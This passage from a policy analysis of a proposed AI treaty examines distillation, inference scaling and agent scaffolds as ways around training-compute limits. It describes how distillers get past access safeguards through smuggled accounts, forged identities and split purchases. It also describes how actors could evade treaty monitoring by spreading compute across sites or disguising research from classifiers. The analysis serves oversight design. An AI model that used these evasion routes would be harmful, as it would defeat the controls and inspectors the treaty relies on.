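A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the method itself is legitimate and says that frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

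The American government has mostly given advice. In April it promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. According to Uren, the administration planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but dropped the plan to avoid a clash with Beijing. By mid-October it had not listed any Chinese model developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing illicit extraction and found that American firms were helping to supply the data.

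In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. She defines distillation as training on another model "using false accounts", which confuses the method with the fraud. The American complaint is that Chinese companies took American models' answers without permission, but the distinction between method and fraud matters for a treaty because a student model is just as capable if its developer paid full price and the teacher model's owner agreed.

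### What distillation does to a treaty

A student model is usually weaker than its teacher, so distillation mainly spreads existing abilities. A treaty that holds back the strongest models therefore also holds back developers who distil from them. Lifland and colleagues use this argument to support slowing American companies, because their Chinese rivals would then have weaker models to distil.

But a student can surpass any one teacher in some areas. Its developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers and train only on the correct ones, or train it on each subject using answers from whichever model is best at that subject. NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies try to combine teachers this way. The student is also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the base model. The developer owns the student's parameters and can run it on its own chips, without the safeguards or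 monitoring that a treaty might require of the sanctioned project.

MIRI's training limits would hardly restrict this kind of distillation. DeepSeek used less than 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune each of its six student models, so none would have needed approval.

To compare possible rules, suppose an insurer buys 50,000 replies to customers' questions from a permitted model, each 500 tokens long, and fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on them. The fine-tuning takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or two and a half hours on one H100. A good rule would exempt the insurer from inspection but not the university group with its ten million worked solutions.

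### Charging the student for its teacher

The simplest rule adds all of the teacher's training compute to the student's, as the European Commission's guidelines do for distilled models. Drafters could instead add a share of it, based on how much of the teacher's output the student used. If the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens and the student trains on 15 billion tokens of its output, a thousandth of the teacher's training compute is added to the student's. Drafters could also ignore the teacher's training and add only the compute used to generate the examples.

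Here are the results for a teacher like R1, with 37 billion active parameters and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training:

| Student | Own training | With writing the examples | With a share of the teacher | With all of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 4 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 2 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
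| University group | 9 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The full charge makes all three illegal under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It effectively bans training on any output from a teacher above the limit, so the insurer would violate it by training on a single purchased reply. The other two charges leave the insurer far below every threshold and bring the university group under monitoring. But neither catches DeepSeek's student, because both count a token of R1's reasoning the same as a token of ordinary web text. A token of that reasoning improves the student much more, and nobody can tell how much more until the student has finished training.

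A rule that counts the computation used to write the examples is still worthwhile, because inspectors can check the count against the seller's records and it catches the largest projects, but it can't be the only rule.

### Banning some outputs as training data

A treaty could instead ban training on the output of models above a set capability. Inspectors would publish a list of those models, so developers would know in advance which ones they could not use as teachers. The insurer would have to use a weaker teacher or apply for a licence. If the list included most of the models on sale, thousands of companies would be in the same position. A sanctioned project would need an exemption to make small, cheap versions of its own model.

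Drafters can't easily exempt small purchases. The thousand examples in *s1* came to about 5 million tokens, a fifth of what the insurer bought, so any volume limit low enough to cover that experiment would also cover the insurer.

Text also doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it. A developer that buys transcripts from a vendor may not know which model produced them, or may prefer not to ask. The problem is worse with web data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and say DeepSeek did not include them on purpose. Every developer that trains on recent web pages has the same problem, so a strict ban would make ordinary pretraining illegal.

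The ban would have to cover only output that a developer requested from a model or acquired knowing that a model had produced it, with an exemption for general collections of web pages. This leaves an obvious loophole, because one laboratory could publish ten million worked solutions generated by a model and another could download them. To close the loophole, the treaty could treat any large collection of model output published after the treaty takes effect as if the developer using it had bought it directly.

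### Guarding the teacher

Far fewer organisations serve strong models than train small ones, so teacher models are easier to inspect. A treaty could require sanctioned projects to withhold full probabilities and raw reasoning, check the identity of large customers and watch for coordinated accounts.

There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the company restricted access to Claude's reasoning and measured the drop in reasoning tokens. A 99% cut would still have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million of its alleged 151 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Distillers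 who get no reasoning can also still collect the model's answers.

Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are closed to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up because of its safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model. If one project guards its model and another doesn't, distillers will use the unguarded one, so the treaty would need the same rules for every host.

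Uren doubts that anything short of closing a model to everyone will be enough. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China pay for smuggled access to American models, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. Sellers forge identity documents or recruit people in poor countries to pass the checks in person. They also sell the saved conversations. Under a treaty, though, the Chinese government would have a duty to shut such sellers down, which it doesn't have now.

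Access rules would require the insurer to pass an identity check and perhaps declare what the replies were for. The NSA, CISA and FBI also make a recommendation that would be more harmful, which is that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If the insurer were wrongly suspected, it could pass bad advice to its customers without knowing why. A treaty should instead require hosts to refuse service openly, with a right of appeal.

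### Testing the student

Testing the finished student model avoids most arguments about where its data came from. The insurer's model would pass easily, and text from the web would need no special treatment. But inspectors can't test every small model, and people who want to hide one won't submit it. The treaty needs some earlier event that inspectors can use to choose which student models to examine.

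A large purchase from a sanctioned project could be that event. The host would report any customer who bought more than, say, a billion tokens of output in a year for training. The insurer, at 25 million tokens, would be far below that threshold. The university group, at 100 billion, would have to explain its plans, count the computation spent on its examples and keep the student model in a declared facility until inspectors had tested it. A distiller could split its purchases among many accounts, as the Chinese companies allegedly did, so hosts would have to look for common ownership and share what they found.

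Access rules don't prevent distillation once the teacher's parameters are public. Anyone with a copy of R1 can privately generate reasoning traces and see the full output probabilities, and no provider can suspend their access. The rules can therefore protect only the abilities that permitted models have and public ones lack, which is another reason for the parties to agree not to publish the parameters of stronger models.

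## Raising capability by spending more compute at inference

A model's owner can still get better results after training by letting the model work longer, giving it more attempts or running more copies of it. MIRI's training limits don't cover these methods, which also work on public models older than the treaty.

### Ways to spend more computation

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model write a longer reasoning trace. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can record intermediate results, detect a mistake and try another approach.

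A user can also ask for many attempts and select one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if a computer can test the code or check the proof. Otherwise the user can take the most common answer, but this fails when the model repeats one mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

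Search checks partial answers, so the model doesn't use compute finishing bad ones. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If a checker can only mark finished answers, the model needs about 1,000 full attempts on average. If it can mark each step, the model needs only about 20 single-step attempts on average.

Running many copies of a model at once mostly saves time. A thousand copies can make a thousand attempts in the time one copy takes to make one, but they can't speed up a single chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

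### Replacing training with inference

In February 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which describes two ways inference could undermine training limits. One is that users could make up for a small training run by spending more on each answer. He offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

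For example, increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, is worth 2.8 orders of magnitude of pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A model trained at MIRI's Strict Threshold would therefore perform like one trained at the much higher limit that Aguirre and Miotti's group proposes.

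Someone with only a few questions can greatly increase inference compute without much hardware. A 10,000-token answer from R1 takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, so using 10,000 times as much compute would take one H100 about two hours at full speed. Doing the same for every customer would take 10,000 times as many chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, therefore expects people to use very large amounts of inference on a few important tasks first. He warns that these could include getting information for chemical or biological weapons. However, if the first human-level systems are very expensive to run, governments may have time to study them before they are widely used.

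Ord acknowledges that current methods often reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help. But he thinks companies are quickly raising that plateau, and points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. OpenAI trained the two models differently, though, which weakens the comparison. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, o3 scored 76% to 88% depending on the setting, while o1-mini and o1-preview scored 8% to 13%, and some of that gap must come from training.

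### Feeding the answers back into training

Ord is also concerned about a loop in which a model uses extra inference to produce better answers, and its developer trains a new model of the same size to give those answers without the extra inference. The new model then uses extra inference to produce still better answers, which are used to train the next model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

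DeepMind used such a loop to train AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The program started with a random network that estimated, for any position, which moves were good and who would win. It played 25,000 games against itself, using the network thousands of times as it searched through possible moves and replies. With this search, it played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games, and repeated the process with the improved network.

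After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to zero. It plateaued after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of the loop, at a rating of 5,185. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055.

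The rules of Go determine who won, so the program's results could be checked with certainty. Maths and programming offer similar checks, but many subjects don't. Ord says it isn't at all clear that the loop would work for language models. It might reach a plateau quickly, need a larger model at each step or require years of engineering. In October 2025 he wrote that nobody had yet seen an AI company use it successfully on language models. He also notes that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training Grok 4 without a clear improvement in performance. Khatri and colleagues found S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own successful attempts. These curves suggest that one method applied to one set of problems soon stops helping.

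Even so, a treaty should count the computation used when a model generates its own training data. Suppose a developer has a model the size of R1 make 100 attempts at each of 800,000 problems, with 5,400 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer keeps one good answer to each problem and trains the model on those answers for two passes, which takes only 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Under MIRI's per-run rule, each round stays below the Monitored Threshold, so the developer could run hundreds of rounds without approval. Under a cumulative rule that includes the computation behind generated data, each round would add 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the developer would reach a limit of 10^23 FLOP in the third round.

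### How much inference replaces how much training

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's concerns against published results from four tests. The tests covered graduate-level science, contest maths, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. He grouped models by the number of tokens they used and by either release date or estimated training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

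In every half-year period, scores rose with more tokens, but by diminishing amounts, and eventually levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually benefit from more tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. At any number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, so developers still needed large training runs to get the best results.

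To find how much extra inference can make up for less training, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, but he reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. His data therefore suggest that making up for less training takes less extra inference than he says.

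A smaller model also uses less compute per token, so token counts alone don't measure compute. If developers increase parameters and training data equally, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller model would then need 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much compute. The difference in size can be smaller, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. At that ratio, 14 times as many tokens would take about ten times as much compute.

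| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces ten times more training |
|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated figure | 25 times the tokens |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 times the tokens |
| Same counts, larger model has 3.2 times the active parameters | 4.5 times the compute |
| Same counts, larger model has 1.4 times the active parameters | 10 times the compute |
| Villalobos and Atkinson (Epoch AI, 2023) | 10 to 100 times the compute |

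The corrected figures are at or below the bottom of the range that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated before reasoning models existed. That is worrying for a training limit, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one score on one test, and Ruiloba Portilla had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models. He also compared models of different ages, so some of the smaller models may have done well because their developers used better methods.

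The exchange rate also varies between tasks. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger of the two gpt-oss models gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, which suggests that extra inference is a poor substitute for training on the hardest problems. But this is only weak evidence, because the comparison covered just two models with two inference settings each.

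The study doesn't cover repeated attempts followed by selection, which is a bigger gap for treaty drafters. The cloud company with 20,000 H100s plans to use this method. A model that stops improving after an hour of reasoning may still solve more problems if it can start again 10,000 times and a computer can check the results.

The data are even less informative about Ord's loop, in which a company trains each model on the previous one's selected answers. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers are choosing smaller models and training them for longer. Relative to the size that makes the best use of training compute, models have been shrinking by half about every 15 months. This makes it cheaper to generate training data, but a company that only wanted to serve its customers cheaply would make the same choice. Inspectors can't tell from public test scores whether a company uses the loop, how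 much each round adds or when the gains stop, so they would need its training records.

### How fast the cost falls

The cost of reaching a given test score is falling quickly, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla gives a median of 73-fold a year, based on the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. At 9-fold a year, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $12,000 in two years. At 50-fold, it would cost $400, and at 73-fold, less than $200.

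The two medians measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's is for the price per token, whereas Ruiloba Portilla multiplied that price by the number of tokens each model used. His result also depends heavily on which scores he includes. He tracked the cheapest model that reached each of several scores, and the median rate of decline was 73-fold. A weighted average gave an implausible 32,000-fold, because o1 was very expensive and inflated the later fall at one score. Without that score, the average was 27-fold, about half of Epoch AI's median.

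The 27-fold rate is more cautious for planning than either median, but none of these rates would necessarily continue under a treaty. Cheaper chips and better methods account for much of the fall in prices, and MIRI's draft would restrict research on both. Prices also depend on competition between companies. A treaty should set any limit on inference in FLOP, because a limit in dollars would allow far more computation each year as prices fell.

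### What existing rules require

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies three problems with rules based on training. Developers can combine a small training run with a lot of inference to stay below a threshold. Safety tests can miss abilities that appear only when a model has more time to reason. Auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they can see may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

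His main example is less convincing. He says that R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, matched o1's reported performance, and takes this as evidence that training compute no longer predicts capability. But DeepSeek also gave R1 a long period of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference. He also writes that an agent's task can involve hundreds of model calls and that the total inference can far exceed the model's training compute. That can happen over a model's lifetime, but not in a task with hundreds of calls. R1 would have to produce more than four billion 10,000-token answers to match V3's training compute.

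He recommends that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget for each call, run safety tests at that maximum and keep reasoning traces from high-risk uses. Testing at the maximum is the most useful of these measures for a treaty, because it would reveal abilities that appear only with long reasoning.

Ansari's finding that existing rules attach no duties to inference is right about their compute thresholds but too broad for the EU. Ord notes that the Code of Practice, which sets out the EU AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models, tells developers to account for inference compute. A developer whose model is below the threshold could still avoid those requirements, unless regulators designate the model anyway.

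Ansari also rates twenty ways to govern inference and finds that fifteen already have a working commercial basis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens, and limit how much each customer can use. But these tools depend on an honest provider, and Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

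### A lower training limit as a margin

Negotiators could leave inference unrestricted and lower the training limit to compensate, which would give inspectors nothing new to check. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 4.5 to 25 times more inference compute to perform as well, lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would offset an increase in inference of about that size.

But the margin is too small to offset a user who applies 10,000 times more inference compute to one problem. By Ord's rule of thumb, that would require a limit of about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, well below MIRI's Monitored Threshold. A lower limit also wouldn't cover existing models, including public ones trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. The margin is worth having for new models if negotiators can agree on it, but it wouldn't affect the cloud company, which is using a model that the treaty already permits.

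### Limits on processing speed

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the computation behind an AI system's outputs. He hopes that this, together with a limit of 10^27 FLOP on total computation, would prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten put the corresponding limit in Miotti and colleagues' proposal at 10^19 FLOP/s. They also list the lower speeds at which licensing would begin, 10^18 FLOP/s for Aguirre and 10^17 FLOP/s for Miotti and colleagues.

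A system running constantly at Aguirre's limit could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds). The table shows what each limit would permit for a model the size of R1, assuming the limit applies to the operations that chips actually perform.

| | Miotti and colleagues (10^19 FLOP/s) | Aguirre (10^20 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at full speed | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
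| Computation in a year | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Answers of 10,000 tokens in a year | 430 billion | 4.3 trillion |
| Copies running at once, at 50 tokens per second each | 2.7 million | 27 million |
| Time to finish the cloud company's job | 30 days | 3 days |

Even under the lower limit, one system's computation over a year could exceed 300 times MIRI's Strict Threshold. Speed limits restrict how many copies can work at once and how quickly they can finish a project, but not how much a patient developer can do in total.

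The rule would also have to specify whether the limit applies to peak speed or actual speed. The cloud company's 20,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, twice Miotti and colleagues' limit. At half speed, they perform just under 10^19 FLOP/s, so the job would be legal if the limit applied to actual speed. Speed also depends on arithmetic precision. Aguirre says that 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but a B200 is about ten times as fast as an H100 only if the B200 uses 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 uses 16-bit.

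Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. Each chip could block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list, or stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renews its licence. Restricting connections works well against large training runs, which need very fast links between chips. It works less well against repeated attempts at the same problem, because a company could split the chips between several sites and compare the answers afterwards.

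The definition in Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* would close that gap in principle. It counts all the computation that could have changed an output, wherever it took place. This includes attempts that a program rejected and the computation used to generate training data, so it would cover Ord's loop. But the count stops where a person has made a significant change to the input, and a company could exploit this by having employees edit the intermediate results. Inspectors would also have to trace work across sites, which they couldn't do using the chips alone.

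### Limits per task and supervision of large users

A limit on computation per task targets the use that Ord expects to come first, which is applying a great deal of computation to a few important problems. A limit of 10^20 FLOP per task, for example, would allow about 135,000 long answers from a model like R1, more than almost anyone needs for an ordinary question. The cloud company would use many thousands of times the limit on each of its problems.

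But someone has to decide what counts as one task. A customer could avoid a limit by dividing a research project into a thousand questions, using several accounts, or saving the results and continuing the next day. Caparelli Piochi's declared budget has the same weakness because it applies to each call separately. A strict limit would also stop useful work, such as a long search for a mathematical proof or a new drug. And hosts couldn't enforce it on open-weight models that people run on their own chips.

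Supervising large users is more practical. A treaty could require every declared data centre to report any customer or internal project that uses more than 10^24 FLOP of inference in a month. That is about 780 H100s running at half speed, which would cost $1.1 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. The cloud company's job would be 26 times the threshold. Some ordinary businesses with millions of customers would also exceed it, so exceeding it should require an explanation but should not in itself be an offence.

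Inspectors could then ask what the work is for, test the model with the same amount of inference, and pause the job if the results were dangerous or the company was using it to automate AI research. They would need to confirm that the chips weren't secretly training a model. They would also need authority to add up the compute used by all accounts and sites that serve the same project, or a company could keep each one just under 10^24.

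This still relies on the host state to let inspectors in and on the host company to keep honest records. A government that runs its own models could falsify the token counts, so its rivals would have to check them against how many chips it used and how long they ran. This is a reason to combine supervision with a limit on computing speed. Reaching Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s takes about 10,000 H100s at full speed. A site of that size is also roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, so a state that tried to hide a single facility above the limit would run a real risk of discovery. Spreading the same chips over many small sites would reduce that risk, and repeated attempts at a problem would work almost as well that way.

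## Agent scaffolds and tools added without any training

The five programmers in the fourth project only write software around a rented model, so MIRI's training limits don't apply to them. A treaty could still prohibit their work as research, but its drafters first need to know how much capability software alone can add and how many other people write it.

### Inside a scaffold

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to fix a program that prints the wrong delivery date for customers in Japan. The scaffold sends the model the request, some general instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as searching files, editing them and running commands. The model can only write text, so it writes a command to search the program for "date". The scaffold runs the search and sends back the results, along with the whole conversation so far, because the model retains nothing between calls.

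The model finds a function that ignores time zones. It writes a correction, which the scaffold saves in the file. The scaffold then runs the program's tests. One fails because the correction has broken the date for Brazil, so the scaffold sends back the error message and the model tries again. This continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on steps. On a long job, the conversation can become too long for the model to read at once. A scaffold with memory has the model summarise the older parts or keep notes in a file.

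Some scaffolds use several copies of the model. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, describes one called Triframe. Before each action, one copy suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

A scaffold can also be tiny. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool, has roughly 100 lines of code. Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) found that mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each request, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

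### The 2023 estimate

Estimates of these gains usually start from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper converts each technique's benefit into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a test score as much. If a scaffold lets a model trained with 10^23 FLOP match a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP that has no scaffold, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

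Many of those techniques involved fine-tuning, for example to teach a model to use a web browser, and a treaty would count that as training. Among the techniques that changed no parameters, asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as using more than 9 times the training compute would. On a programming test, an agent called LATS gave a gain equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that 10 to 100 times more inference compute can replace ten times more training compute, so the extra inference may explain much of LATS's gain.

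Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Their figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools, which leaves less for a scaffold to add.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Programming tests suggest that the effect of scaffolds has shrunk. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares published results on fixing software bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems, depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 combined was 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that spread may reflect the difference between the two models. With Opus 4.5 alone, mini-SWE-agent came within 0.8 points of a much more elaborate scaffold.

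Liu and Han provide better evidence because they also measured how much results vary by chance. They ran seven recent models in three scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. The choice of scaffold mattered more for some models, but the same scaffold could do better with one model and worse with another. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one of Alibaba's models, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with one of DeepSeek's.

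METR found much the same on longer tasks, where neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex clearly beat its own general-purpose scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variation in results to the scaffold, but it attributes only 2.7% to the model, probably because the three models it compared were similar in ability.

Scaffolds still make a large difference on less familiar tasks. On one ARC puzzle test, the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old actions instead of deleting them, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model wrote a sixth as much text, so extra inference can't explain the gain. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that a small change to an agent's instructions raised average scores in all four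 setups it tested on ARC-AGI-3, but had small, mixed effects on command-line tasks.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The biggest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two. Starace had turned off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made a scaffold with a planning step more useful than usual.

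So the effect has shrunk in programming, where developers have worked hardest, but inspectors can't assume it is small everywhere. These studies also tested single agents or small teams, so they provide little evidence about several hundred copies sharing notes for weeks, as the five programmers plan.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds to help a weak one, GPT-5.4-mini, with tests of reasoning about what other people think. Its score rose from about 0.49 to 0.76 on average and 0.91 at best. This resembles distillation, but the strong model passes on its skill as a program instead of training examples, so no treaty rule about student models would apply. However, the skill is narrow, and the study found less room for improvement in stronger models.

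### Banned research or permitted software

MIRI's draft is inconsistent about scaffolds. Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. That seems to exempt scaffolds, but Article VIII, which restricts research, doesn't use the defined phrase. It covers research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its four examples all concern training methods or chips, not scaffolds, but the list is not exhaustive.

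Scher and colleagues also write in their notes that the ban would need to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in inference algorithms. Whether the ban covers scaffolds and tools added without training therefore depends on which passage a lawyer relies on.

| Work | Under the text of Article VIII | Under the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Training method that needs a tenth of the compute | Restricted | Restricted |
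| Scaffold for medical diagnosis only | Permitted | Permitted |
| General scaffold that makes agents much more capable | Restricted if it materially advances towards superintelligence | Restricted |
| Scaffold for automating AI research | Probably restricted, for the same reason | Restricted |

The notes are commentary, so the articles would presumably prevail. An ordinary improvement to a programming agent would then be permitted. The five programmers' scaffold would probably be restricted if they used it for AI research, but they couldn't be sure until the technical body's Research Controls division ruled on it.

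The division would classify restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. States would have to monitor Controlled research and open it to review. They would have to prevent Banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. If the division classified general scaffold improvements as Banned, a lecturer who taught students to write a better agent loop would be breaking the treaty.

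### Verifying a research ban

Scher, the draft's first author, returned to the problem in June with *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely, but leaves open which research to ban. Some, such as whistleblower rewards, interviews and search warrants, are for finding secret projects. Organisations likely to do restricted research would declare themselves and accept auditors, automated reviews of their code and checks before publication. On monitored chips, inspectors could review training code and scan models' inputs and outputs. The remaining measures are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

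Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft lets anyone own up to twice that many without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually want to use a large, monitored cluster. Inspectors there could check whether the training code contains methods that nobody knew before the treaty.

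This check is one of Scher's favourites, but it wouldn't find a new scaffold, because there is no training run to inspect. Code review might find it if the programmers worked for a declared organisation, but the five programmers are unlikely to have declared themselves. Detection would then depend on informers and the company that rents them the model. That company could use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to look for signs of restricted research in prompts, tool use and answers. AI companies already use classifiers to detect other prohibited uses. Scher expects that adding AI research to the uses they detect would be fairly easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covers everything would be hard. Users could also disguise their work.

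A ban could reduce the amount of research without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. Scher also seems to assume that research needs people. If a permitted model can do the research, a few lawbreakers could use it to replace many of the researchers who quit.

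### Permitted models doing AI research

MIRI's draft mostly does not restrict inference because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem to advance superintelligence much. They added that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an old one for dangerous research.

That judgement now looks out of date. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 or 1.8 times what it was before.

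The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

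Epoch AI's test from October seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain.

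The two findings are compatible because METR studied a company where people and models work together, whereas Epoch AI asked models to carry out a whole research project alone. According to the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A violator would also have people to do this. The five programmers can choose the questions and leave the experiments to the model, so METR's evidence is closer to their case.

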